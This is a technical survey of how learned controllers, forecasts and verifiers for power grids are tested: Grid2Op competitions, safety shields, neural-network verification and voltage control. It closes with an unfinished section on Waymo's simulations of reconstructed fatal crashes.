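Power divides among all the available routes in a grid, with more flowing where the reactance (the opposition to alternating current) is lower, so operators cannot send it down a chosen line. Each line has a limit, because carrying too much power makes it heat up and sag towards the ground. If the overload lasts, the line disconnects and its power moves to the remaining lines, which may then overload too.

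Suppose three identical lines carry 240 MW to a city, so each carries 80 MW, below its limit of 100 MW. If a storm takes out one line, the other two carry 120 MW each. When one of them disconnects because of the overload, the last line has to carry all 240 MW and disconnects too, and the city loses its supply. A controller can stop this cascade by cutting the flow to 200 MW before a second line disconnects. For example, it could lower the output of a distant power station by 40 MW and raise the output of one inside the city by the same amount.

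Switching lines costs almost nothing, whereas changing generation is expensive because the grid operator has to compensate the power companies. In another invented example, two lines connect the same two places. The first has half the reactance of the second, so it carries two thirds of the power. When a total of 180 MW flows, the first line carries 120 MW, which is over its 100 MW limit, and the second carries 60 MW, which is under its 200 MW limit. Disconnecting the first line removes the overload because the second can carry all 180 MW, but the supply then depends on a single line.

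Operators can also regroup the lines, generators and consumers connected at a substation. These connect to metal bars called busbars, and moving some of them to a second busbar splits the substation in two and changes the routes that power can take. Seven connections can be grouped on two busbars in 64 ways. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) count 55 possible actions for one such substation, since most of the other groupings would leave a generator or consumer without a line. Some substations in their larger grids have more than 65,000 possible configurations.

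### Grid2Op and the competitions

Grid2Op is an open-source simulator from RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid. After each action, it calculates the new flow on every line. It is the basis of Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition series that RTE launched in 2019 with an earlier simulator. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), describes how the competitions became harder over time.

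| Year | Grid | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations | First competition, with switching actions only |
| Spring 2020 | 36 substations | Planned outages for maintenance |
| Late 2020 | 36 and 118 substations | An opponent that disconnects lines, varying shares of renewable energy, and control of generation |
| 2021 | 36 substations | An alarm for calling a human operator |
| 2022 and 2023 | 118 substations | Batteries, and an energy mix with less than 3% fossil fuels |

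*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the late 2020 competition. An episode lasted one simulated week, divided into 2,016 steps of five minutes. At each step, the controller received the flow on every line, the production and consumption at every substation, and how long any line had been disconnected. It could then act or do nothing. The episode ended if any consumers lost their supply.

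Some rules imitate the limits of real equipment. By default, Grid2Op allows a controller to change only one substation and one line per step, and the controller must then wait before changing them again. A line that is overloaded for too long disconnects. In the RL2Grid version, this happens after more than two steps, so a controller facing the three-line cascade would have about ten minutes to respond.

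The competition scored each of 24 test weeks on a scale from −100 to 100. An immediate blackout scored −100, lasting only as long as a controller that does nothing scored 0, and finishing the week scored 80. The last 20 points were for reducing operating costs, and no team earned any of them. The organisers chose the weeks to cover a range of difficult conditions, so the average score doesn't give the failure rate in ordinary operation.

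The tests targeted four kinds of trouble:

- **Planned outages.** Maintenance takes a line out of service for several hours, on a schedule that the controller knows in advance.
- **Forecast error.** A controller can simulate the immediate effect of an action, but it doesn't know how demand and generation will change afterwards.
- **Unusual renewable output.** In the adaptability track, teams trained on energy mixes with 10% to 30% renewables, and the organisers tested their controllers on unfamiliar mixes.
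- **Sudden loss of a line.** In the robustness track, an opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times.

In 2021 the opponent attacked about once a day and never disconnected several lines at once. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) explains that an overly aggressive opponent makes the competition unrealistic, while a predictable one lets controllers learn its pattern of attacks. Adaptive stress testing would search for the most likely way to cause a blackout. This opponent does not, so a controller that survives it may still have weaknesses that such a search would find.

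### How well the controllers did

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks in late 2020, scoring 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. The organisers' handwritten controller scored about 25 in the robustness track. Nine of the 24 weeks in that track were not finished by any team's controller, and nearly all of these were in winter, when demand is high. In the adaptability track, seven weeks remained unfinished, all with at least 27% renewables. Some of these weeks may have been impossible to finish, but Marot and colleagues point out that there are too many combinations of actions to identify the best response.

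The competition gives mixed evidence about how much learning helped. The runner-up in the adaptability track scored 49.32 without learning, by simulating 200 selected actions and choosing among them. A similar controller came only fifth in the robustness track, with 41.38. In 2022 the winner used learning, but the controllers in second and third place did not.

RL2Grid makes learning methods easier to compare because each receives the same information and chooses from the same actions. Its episodes last a month instead of a week. The table shows the average share of the month that the grid survived under PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that improves a controller in small steps. Each controller could choose from 50 switching actions.

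| Grid | PPO alone | Acts only when a line reaches 95% of its limit | Also restores the original connections when the grid is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, no opponent | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

None of the three methods tested on these switching tasks scored above 0.29 on the larger grids, equivalent to less than nine days. Marchesini and colleagues limited training to 48 hours, so longer training might improve these results. But the contrast with the 14-substation grid shows that success on a small grid is weak evidence of success on a large one. Real grids are larger still, with hundreds or thousands of busbars.

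Marchesini and colleagues also trained a version of PPO that was penalised whenever it exceeded explicit safety limits. On the small grid, it overloaded lines even more than the versions without these limits. They suggest that the penalties made the task too hard to learn. Including a safety requirement in the training score therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained controller will meet it.

### What happens when an opponent attacks

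Van der Sar and colleagues compared PPO with two simple controllers on a 14-substation grid, in episodes of about four weeks. The first controller did nothing. Whenever a line came close to its limit, the second, which they call greedy, simulated every available action and chose the one that left the lowest peak loading.

| Controller | Share of episode survived, no opponent | Share survived, with opponent |
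|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 9.0% |
| PPO, trained without the opponent | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| PPO, trained with the opponent | 57.9% | 5.7% |
| PPO with the best design choices combined (a separate version for each column) | 96.9% | 8.6% |

No controller completed an episode against the opponent. The greedy controller lasted about two and a half days on average, and the best learned controller slightly less. However, the learned controllers took only about 2 to 4 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 370 for the greedy controller.

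These results may reflect an unreasonable test as much as poor controllers. Van der Sar and colleagues cite other work in which losing certain lines made this grid almost impossible to operate, and they suggest repeating the experiments with a more balanced opponent. Tests of aircraft collision avoidance have the same problem when pilots swerve at the last second. The greedy controller's poor result also suggests that the test was unreasonable, but that controller looks only one step ahead, so one that plans further might survive longer.

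Training against the opponent improved performance slightly in the attacked grid but reduced it greatly in the undisturbed one. Other training settings also differed between the two versions and could explain part of the loss. By contrast, *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) reports that controllers from the late 2020 competition, which had faced an opponent, beat a leading controller from the spring competition both with and without attacks. But different teams built the controllers, so the opponent may not be why the later ones were better.

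### The rules that designers added

Because of results like these, designers now combine the learned component with handwritten rules. The simplest rule is to do nothing until a line is close to its limit. A winning team introduced it in 2019, and all the later competition controllers in the survey use a version of it. The rule helps because the grid is usually fine and unnecessary switching can destabilise it. It also means the controller no longer has to learn when to leave the grid alone.

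In the survey's experiments without an opponent, a controller that acted when a line reached 80% of its limit survived 45% of the episode. With a threshold of 95% it survived 87%, and with 99% it survived 97%. The 99% threshold also gave the longest survival against the opponent.

A real operator could not wait that long, because transmission operators generally follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to stay secure after the loss of any single component. In the three-line example, they would keep the total flow at or below 200 MW from the start, so that losing one line would leave at most 100 MW on each of the others. A controller that waits for 99% would let the three lines carry almost 300 MW, and losing one would put nearly 150 MW on each of the other two. The threshold that works best in the simulator could be unsafe on a real grid, because the simulator doesn't penalise a controller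 for being unprepared for a failure that never happens.

Simulating an action before taking it is nearly as common. All top ten teams in both tracks of the late 2020 competition did this, including those with learned controllers. But simulating every possible action can take too long. The greedy controller in the survey needed 370 milliseconds to check 133 actions, or about 2.8 milliseconds each. At that speed, checking the 67,000 actions of the 36-substation grid would take three minutes of every five-minute step, and simulating a larger grid takes longer. A learned component can help by producing a shortlist of actions to simulate.

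Teams also cut the list of actions permanently. Every leading team in late 2020 used at most 1,000 actions. The runners-up in the robustness track ran a greedy controller on the full list, recorded which actions it chose and kept about 200. They then trained a network to imitate the greedy controller and improved the network with reinforcement learning.

A shorter list of actions can leave out one that the grid needs in an unusual situation. When van der Sar and colleagues cut the list from 133 actions to 9, the greedy controller's survival without an opponent fell from 100% to 52%. Against the opponent, survival rose from 9.0% to 9.9%, possibly because the nine actions were chosen for robustness. The right list therefore depends on which failures the designers expect.

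Another common addition is to reconnect lines as soon as the rules allow. In the survey's experiments, this made little difference without an opponent, because lines rarely disconnected. With the opponent, removing automatic reconnection from a trained controller cut its survival from 5.7% to 2.5%.

### A shield that blocks unsafe actions

A runtime shield is a separate program that checks each action just before the controller carries it out. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one in three steps:

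1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead with that action.
3. If any line would exceed the limit, the shield blocks the action and substitutes a safer one or does nothing.

Malik also measures how close the grid comes to an overload. The margin at time $t$ is

$$m_t = 1 - \max_i \frac{f_{i,t}}{c_i},$$

where $f_{i,t}$ is the flow on line $i$ and $c_i$ is its limit. The smallest margin during a run is the robustness value for the requirement that no line ever exceeds its limit. In the three-line example, the margin is 0.2 before the storm and −0.2 after it. A negative margin doesn't always lead to a blackout, because the controller still has time to respond.

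The study compared ordinary PPO controllers with a two-level design, in which a learned policy chooses a goal for the grid's connections and a lower level carries it out. The controllers were trained on a 14-substation grid and also tested on a larger one without retraining. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived (of 200) | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per episode |
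|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, no forced outage | PPO | 164 | 92% | none |
| | PPO with shield | 188 | 89% | not reported |
| 14 substations, one line lost | PPO | 50 | 121% | none |
| | PPO with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two-level with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | PPO | 200 | 88% | none |
| | Shield without two levels | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Two-level without shield | 200 | 98% | none |
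| | Two-level with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

The strongest evidence for the shield is that it raised survival after the loss of a line from 50 to 158 steps. The further rise to 200 steps with the two-level controller probably has another cause, since the shield blocked only one of that controller's actions in every four episodes. The outage test did not include a two-level controller without a shield, so it cannot separate the effect of the shield from that of the two-level design. On the larger grid, every version survived to the end, including the two without a shield.

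The episodes were also very short, at 200 steps, or less than 17 hours. The survey's standard PPO controllers lasted more than a day on average against repeated attacks, though the attacks differed, so the comparison is only approximate. A test of this length cannot show whether a shielded controller would survive a week.

Malik's paper is a preprint with some inconsistencies. It describes the larger grid as having 118 buses, but elsewhere gives it 59 lines and 37 loads, which matches Grid2Op's 36-substation grid. The shield's limit is 100% in the main text and 98% in the appendix, and the text still contains an unfinished note about replacing the figures. The numbers need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

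More generally, a shield can block an action that would make an unsafe grid safer but not fully safe. In the three-line example, each remaining line carries 120 MW after the storm. Suppose the controller proposes cutting the total flow to 210 MW, or 105 MW per line. A shield that allows nothing above 100 MW would block this, and if its substitute is to do nothing, each line would stay at 120 MW. A better shield would compare the proposed action with doing nothing and choose the less dangerous one.

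The shield in this study predicted outcomes with the same simulator that then produced them, so its predictions were probably more accurate than they would be on a real grid. Malik notes that a real shield would need its own fast and reliable model. Testing the shield with deliberate errors in that model would better show how much protection it offers.

### What the simulator leaves out

Grid2Op calculates steady flows at five-minute intervals. On a real grid, losing a line can make generators swing against each other or voltages collapse within seconds. An action that leads to safe steady flows in the simulator could therefore cause a failure on a real grid before the flows settle. In the competitions, the simulator also controlled voltage and kept generation equal to demand, so the scores don't measure how well a controller would do either task.

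Protection equipment is much simpler in the simulator too. Grid2Op disconnects overloaded lines according to fixed rules, whereas real protective devices respond to several measurements and can disconnect a healthy line by mistake. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real operators also do everything they can to prevent overheating instead of waiting for a line to disconnect.

The simulated controller receives complete information without delay, and its action takes effect at the next step. On a real grid, measurements can arrive late or contain errors, and a switching command can fail. The simulation also has no human operators, so it cannot show what happens when someone in the control room is changing the same part of the grid.

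Marchesini and colleagues recommend making the simulations more realistic in several other ways. The demand and generation data are synthetic, and real substations restrict which connections can move to which busbar. They also want tests to cover the loss of each component in turn, as the N−1 rule requires, instead of a few random losses. With 186 lines and 1,000 possible actions, checking the loss of each line after each action takes 186,000 simulations. At 2.8 milliseconds each, running them one after another would take almost nine minutes, which is longer than a five-minute step. Engineers would have to run them in parallel, use a faster approximation or simulate fewer cases.

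### Advice for people in control rooms

Grid companies have so far tried these methods mainly as a way to advise human operators. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, developed a tool that recommends switching actions to its operators for the same day or the next. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes it as an optimisation method, so it is evidence for the value of switching and not for learned controllers. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the tool showed that even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%, but grid operators still use switching very little.

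Planning a day ahead gives the software more time and lets it consider what operators care about. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) include the worst line loading under the N−1 rule among their four goals. They also count switching actions, which the competition score ignored. They use exhaustive and evolutionary search, so this is another case where practical grid work does not depend on a learned controller.

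*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents a prototype of a learned adviser that combines a neural network with a tree search. When a line is overloaded, the adviser produces a ranked list of switching actions in less than a second. The operator can test each suggestion in a simulation before deciding what to do. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a later version in which the operator can also set a preference between switching and changing generation.

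In Germany, the *InnOpTEM* project is developing four methods for choosing switching actions, one of which uses several learned controllers together. Its developers held workshops with control-room operators and see the methods mainly as decision support for now. A report from NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, finds that existing software for choosing switching actions is too slow for use during the day and that its user interfaces are too basic for control rooms.

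Leaving the decision to a person adds a safeguard only if that person has enough time and information to recognise bad advice. The 2021 competition addressed part of this problem by rewarding controllers that raised an alarm before a blackout and identified the right area of the grid. To discourage constant alarms, it limited how often controllers could raise them.

Some advice would also be hard to check. One of the leading controllers in late 2020 sometimes made up to 15 substation changes in a row, while the winner usually made one and never more than six. An operator can test a single change in a simulation, but judging the first of 15 means predicting the other 14 as well. The competition scores do not measure whether people make better decisions with such advice. Researchers could test this by giving operators the same simulated emergencies with and without the adviser, including some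 in which its advice is wrong.

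## Learned forecasts, state estimates and voltage control in power grids

Controllers in Grid2Op receive complete and accurate information about the grid. Operators of real grids must piece that information together from forecasts and a limited number of meters, and learned components can do part of this work. Other learned components control voltage in the local networks that supply homes and businesses.

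### Four tasks and their dangerous errors

A load forecast predicts how much electricity customers will use, and a solar forecast predicts the output of solar panels. Operators use both to decide which power stations to run and how much reserve to keep ready. The dangerous error is to underestimate peak demand, because an idle power station may take hours to start. If the reserve runs out, the grid's frequency falls, and operators may have to cut off some customers to prevent a wider blackout.

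The average error can hide this danger. Suppose operators keep 50 MW in reserve. One forecast is 20 MW too low in every hour of the day. Another is 5 MW too low in 23 hours but 80 MW too low at the evening peak. The second forecast has the smaller average error (about 8 MW instead of 20), yet it leaves the grid 30 MW short at the peak.

State estimation works out the voltages and power flows across a whole grid from meters that cover only part of it. Conventional software looks for the state that best fits both the readings and the laws of electricity. A learned estimator fills the gaps with patterns from its training data, so it may go wrong after someone switches a line and those patterns no longer apply. If it reports 90 MW on a line that is carrying 110 MW and has a limit of 100 MW, nobody acts, and the line heats up until it sags or disconnects.

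Security assessment predicts whether the grid would withstand a fault, such as the loss of any single line under the N−1 rule. Conventional software simulates each fault in turn, while a trained neural network classifies the grid as secure or insecure directly from its current state. Classifying a secure grid as insecure wastes money on unnecessary changes to generation, but the opposite error is more dangerous because it leaves operators unprepared. In the earlier example of three lines supplying a city, operators might let almost 300 MW flow, and the loss of one line would then start a cascade.

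Voltage control keeps the local voltage close to its intended value, which engineers call 1 per unit. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) uses an acceptable range of 0.95 to 1.05. Solar panels can push the voltage above this range, and heavy demand can pull it below. Inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, can correct the voltage by changing their real or reactive power. Reactive power supports voltage without delivering net energy. If a controller fails to keep the voltage within range, high voltage can damage appliances and low voltage can make motors overheat.

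### Accuracy near the security limit

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) trained neural networks on simulated data from standard test grids to classify grid states as safe or unsafe. They describe each test grid by its number of buses, or connection points. A state was safe if the grid would stay within its limits after the loss of any line in a chosen set.

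| Test grid | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "unsafe" | Unsafe states called safe | Share of "safe" verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses, simplified physics | 97.8% | 78.3% | 15 of 1,174 | 4.6% |
| 162 buses, simplified physics | 99.4% | 49.8% | 11 of 1,493 | 0.7% |
| 14 buses, full power flow and stability | 99.8% | 99.0% | 0 of 1,485 | 0 of 12 |
| 162 buses, full power flow and uncertain demand | 90.5% | 76.6% | 609 of 13,944 | 16.2% |

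The 14-bus network has the highest accuracy, but a program that always answered "unsafe" would score nearly as well, since only 15 of the 1,500 test states were safe. In the last row, about one in six "safe" verdicts was wrong. The error rate for "safe" verdicts could be higher or lower on a working grid, because it depends on what share of its states are safe.

When the researchers plotted 1,000 new states of the 9-bus grid, the network's errors lay along the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Operators most need a reliable answer there, because the cheapest way to run a grid often loads some lines up to their limits. A test set with many easy states far from the boundary would raise the measured accuracy without making the network more useful.

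### Searching every input for the worst error

Testing more states helps, but some always remain untested. For small neural networks, analysts can search the whole range of inputs instead. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum $\hat z$ of its inputs and outputs $z = \max(0, \hat z)$, so it is either on or off. If we knew which neurons were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula. But 150 neurons have $2^{150}$ possible on-off patterns, too many to try one by one.

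Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis handle this with mixed-integer linear programming, which gives each neuron a variable $b$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le U b, \qquad z \le \hat z - L(1-b).$$

Here $L$ and $U$ are lower and upper limits on $\hat z$. Setting $b = 0$ forces the output to zero, and $b = 1$ forces it to equal $\hat z$. A solver searches for the input with the largest error. It can discard a group of on-off patterns once it has calculated that none of them can produce a larger error than the largest found so far.

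In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) applied this to neural networks that predict the cheapest way to share demand among power stations. They generated 100,000 demand patterns for each test grid, varying every load independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They trained five networks per grid, each with 150 neurons. The table shows how far the networks' plans exceeded a generator's limits, averaged over the five networks.

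| Test grid | Maximum demand | Average over the test patterns | Worst of all 100,000 patterns | Worst case found by the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 6,254 MW | 0.7 MW | 52 MW | 271 MW |
| 57 buses | 1,251 MW | 0.2 MW | 4 MW | 24 MW |
| 118 buses | 4,242 MW | 8 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW |
| 300 buses | 23,526 MW | 15 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst plan assigned a generator 998 MW more than it could deliver, almost a quarter of maximum demand. The largest line overload there was 511 MW, compared with 16 MW in the 100,000 patterns. On the 57-bus grid, the solver found that no demand pattern in the range would overload a line, which sampling alone could not have established.

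The search complements simulation because it produces the exact input that causes the worst error, which engineers can then replay in a simulator. But it doesn't show how often that input would occur. The loads varied independently in this study, so the worst pattern might combine very high demand in one town with very low demand in the next, whereas real loads tend to rise and fall together. Engineers can exclude such patterns by adding constraints to the search, and they should exclude physically impossible inputs in the same way. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found that their 9-bus classifiers would label wind power as safe up to 97% to 99% of the maximum. When they required generation to match demand, this fell to about 90%, close to the true limit of 92.5%.

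Proving what a neural network will output does not prove that the output is correct for the grid. One of the 9-bus classifiers provably outputs "safe" whenever all four of its inputs are in the lowest 32.7% of their ranges, but dense sampling suggests that the grid is reliably safe only up to 31.7%.

### Where exact search stops working

The time the solver needs can grow very quickly with the number of neurons. For the first 162-bus classifier in the table on accuracy, the solver gave no answer within 50 minutes on a version with 400 neurons and all its connections. After the researchers removed the weakest 80% of the connections and retrained the network, the solver took 22 seconds. Harder questions also take longer. The 2020 study found the largest difference between the predicted plan and the cheapest plan for 118 buses, but could not find it within three hours for 162 or 300.

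To save time, Venzke and colleagues also fixed any neuron that was always on or always off in their data, which removed more than half of the on-off choices. This weakens their claim to an exact guarantee, because an input outside the data might switch one of those neurons.

Faster methods calculate a guaranteed limit on the error instead of the exact worst case. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a program that calculates a linear bound on the network's output. If the bound is too loose to give an answer, the program splits the range of inputs into smaller boxes and repeats the calculation. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

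### Training against the worst case

Retraining on worst cases can also improve the network. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis searched near each training state for a small change that would make the 9-bus classifier give a wrong verdict. They added the 1,152 states they found to the training data and retrained the network, and its accuracy on unseen states rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. Training on failures had not helped the taxiing aircraft, perhaps because a picture of a runway crossing may not show where the centreline is, whereas the classifier's four inputs fully determine the state of the simulated grid. The grid study reports no comparison with a network retrained on 1,152 extra ordinary states, so part of the gain may come from having more data.

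In the 2020 study, the worst errors occurred at the edges of the input range. Cutting 8 percentage points from each end reduced them by more than 80% on three test grids. Designers can therefore train a network on a wider range than they will use it in. This is harder at the upper end, where demand peaks, because above 100% loading there is often no plan that meets all the demand within the limits, and so no correct answer for the network to learn from.

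Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, included worst-case limits in the training. They used the full equations for alternating current, whereas the 2020 study had treated voltage as constant. For the first 50 of 1,000 passes through the training data, they penalised only the network's ordinary errors. They then added a penalty based on a guaranteed upper limit on its worst violations, first for voltages and line currents and, after 300 passes, for generators too. The table shows how far, in per unit, the predicted voltages could fall outside their limits.

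| Test grid | Ordinary training: worst of 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: guaranteed limit | Worst-case training: worst of 5,000 tests | Worst-case training: guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The calculation stopped after five minutes, when the true worst case could still be anywhere between 0.01 and the guaranteed limit of 53, so a state that reaches 53 may not exist. Worst-case training narrowed the range to between 0.05 and 0.35, which is still too wide for a grid with a tolerance of about 0.05.

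The improvement came with larger errors in the power that the network assigned to individual loads. On the 793-bus grid, these errors averaged about 10% after ordinary training and 15% after worst-case training. The total across the grid was still within about 1%, because errors at different places cancelled out. The local errors still matter, since each customer needs power at their own connection. Small voltage errors can matter too. Giraud and colleagues calculate that on a line with very low reactance, an error of 0.01 per unit in voltage becomes an error of about 50 per unit in current.

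### Learned voltage control against a simple rule

The usual alternative to a learned voltage controller is droop control, a fixed rule that responds in proportion to the voltage deviation. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) compares the two in closed-loop simulations of a charging hub whose vehicle batteries support the local grid. The droop rule does nothing between 0.98 and 1.02 per unit and uses its full capacity at 0.90 and 1.10, so at 0.94 it uses half. The table shows the number of hours in which the average voltage was below 0.95.

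| Loading | Neither controller | Learned controller | Droop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, without vehicle constraints | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Mild, with vehicle constraints | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Heavy, with or without constraints | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The learned controller had no clear advantage in any of these tests. Under heavy loading, neither method reduced the number of hours with low voltage, so the batteries were probably too small. That count uses the average voltage across the local grid, so it can leave out hours when homes at the far end of a cable are below the limit.

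*OpenG2G* (2026) tested controllers that support voltage by changing how much work a data centre does. The learned controller kept more of the data centre's work running on smaller grids, but it allowed more voltage violations than an optimisation method with detailed information about the grid.

Results were better in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026), which used a model of a real local grid. One learned component detected violations, and another decided how much power to curtail. Together they reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9%. Measurement noise made almost no difference, but errors in the grid model worsened the results more.

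That difference makes sense because noise varies from one reading to the next, while a wrong model can push every decision in the same direction. Suppose a model predicts that each 10 kW of solar power raises the voltage by 0.010 per unit. If the voltage starts at 1.00 and the limit is 1.05, a controller using that model would allow 50 kW. If the true rise is 0.012, the voltage will reach 1.06 on every sunny day. The study suggests recalibrating the model or retraining the controller during operation.

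A controller can also keep the voltage within limits but be impractical because it makes too many adjustments. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024) tested one that adjusted 17 tap changers, mechanical switches that change a transformer's voltage in steps. It moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 simulated scenarios. The training score had not rewarded leaving equipment alone, which operators care about. When the researchers added that reward, the number of adjustments fell.

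### Laboratory tests with real equipment

*Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) notes that connecting experimental equipment to a live grid would be too risky. Engineers can instead connect it to a digital twin, a model of a particular real system. In a power hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulator calculates the grid's voltage in real time, and an amplifier applies that voltage to a real inverter or battery. Sensors measure the resulting current, which the simulator uses to calculate the next voltage.

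*Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* tested a learned voltage controller in such a set-up and reports that the hardware results confirmed the software-only results. In *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026), the researchers trained a large network and then trained a smaller one to imitate it, so that the controller could run fast enough on an inverter's own processor. They simulated a change in load and then repeated the test on a real three-phase inverter. As with networks that imitate collision-avoidance tables, engineers have to test the small network itself.

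These tests are good evidence about the inverter but weaker evidence about the surrounding grid, which is still simulated. If a cable's resistance is wrong in the model, the laboratory test will contain the same error. *OptiQU* (2026) therefore treats laboratory testing as a stage every control method must pass before field use, not as a replacement for field trials.

### False measurements and conventional fallbacks

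Meters can fail, and attackers can falsify their readings. False data can hide an overload from a state estimator or make a controller raise a voltage that is already too high. A system that copes with random noise may still fail under deliberate changes, which may all be chosen to push it towards the same harmful result. One defence is to train the system on disturbed measurements, as *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) does. This mainly protects against disturbances similar to those in the training data.

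Physical checks do not depend on training data. If meters show 100 MW entering a substation and 115 MW leaving it, at least one reading is wrong. Designers can check a neural network's output in the same way. Giraud and colleagues tested a neural network that predicts only the generator settings. A conventional solver then calculates the remaining voltages and flows, so power balances exactly at every connection point. This method was 40 to 140 times faster than a fully conventional calculation. Predicting every voltage with a neural network was thousands of times faster than the conventional calculation, but left the local errors described above.

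They also suggest lowering any generator setting that exceeds its limit to that limit. Another generator then has to supply the difference, so designers need to check the whole plan again. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes networks with built-in repair steps that turn a prediction into a plan that satisfies all the stated constraints.

For security assessment, the natural fallback is the conventional calculation. On the 14-bus grid, it took 0.22 seconds per state, compared with 0.00007 seconds for the network. Checking 10,000 states conventionally would take about 37 minutes. Screening them all with the network and rechecking only the most doubtful tenth conventionally would take about four minutes. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis propose detailed calculations for the critical cases only. Those cases should include "safe" verdicts close to the boundary as well as "unsafe"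 ones, because otherwise nobody would recheck the false "safe" verdicts.

### Evidence from working grids

Forecasting models are the easiest of these components to check in operation, because operators soon learn the actual demand. A false "secure" classification is much harder to notice, because the fault that would reveal it usually does not happen. The classifier and generation-planning studies used simulated data from standard test grids, so they do not show how often such errors would occur in a control room.

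Some voltage studies come closer to real conditions. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) tested its controllers on a day of university campus load and generation data that was not used in training. But recorded data cannot show how real equipment would have responded to the controllers' actions. The low-voltage congestion study calls for tests with field data or real hardware that include communication delays and the legal rules for curtailing customers' power.

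An operator could collect some of the missing evidence by running a network alongside the conventional software for a year, without giving the network any control. Engineers would record every disagreement, paying particular attention to those near the grid's limits and after changes to its layout. This would measure how often the network classifies the grid as secure when the conventional software classifies it as insecure. It would not reveal errors that the two share, such as those caused by a wrong line rating in the grid model.

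## Waymo's reconstructed crashes, generated scenes and failures found on the road

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities. Unlike most learned components in power grids, these taxis have a public operating record, so outsiders can compare what the company found in simulation with what its cars have done on the road.

### Fatal crashes with a different driver

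Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, asked whether Waymo's software would have avoided real crashes that killed people in Chandler, Arizona, where the company already ran its service. All six authors worked for Waymo. The method is counterfactual simulation, which changes one thing about a past event and works out what would have followed. It had five steps:

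1. Identify the fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and request the records.
2. Reconstruct how the vehicles moved before the impact.
3. Label the road user who made the first unexpected move as the initiator, and the one who had to react as the responder.
4. Replace one human driver at a time with Waymo's software and simulate the scene.
5. Add up the results for each role.

Waymo (2021) said in a blog post that it excluded crashes its cars would not face, such as those outside their operational design domain. That left 72 crashes. According to Claims Journal's *Alphabet's Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021), 20 of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In 19 of the 72, the software took each role in turn, for a total of 91 simulations. The responder counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

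| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | Outcome unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The perfect score in the first row shows that the software avoided the mistakes these drivers made. For example, if a crash began because someone ran a red light, a car that stops at red lights would not cause it. The score is weak evidence about mistakes that only software would make, because human crashes contain few of them. Scanlon and colleagues warn that the 72 crashes may not represent those an automated fleet would have.

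The researchers also ran each case only once and did not model uncertainty in the reconstructions or in the software's performance. Results on the GoMentum track varied widely between runs of the same test, so some of the 84 avoided collisions might occur if the researchers reran those cases at slightly different speeds.

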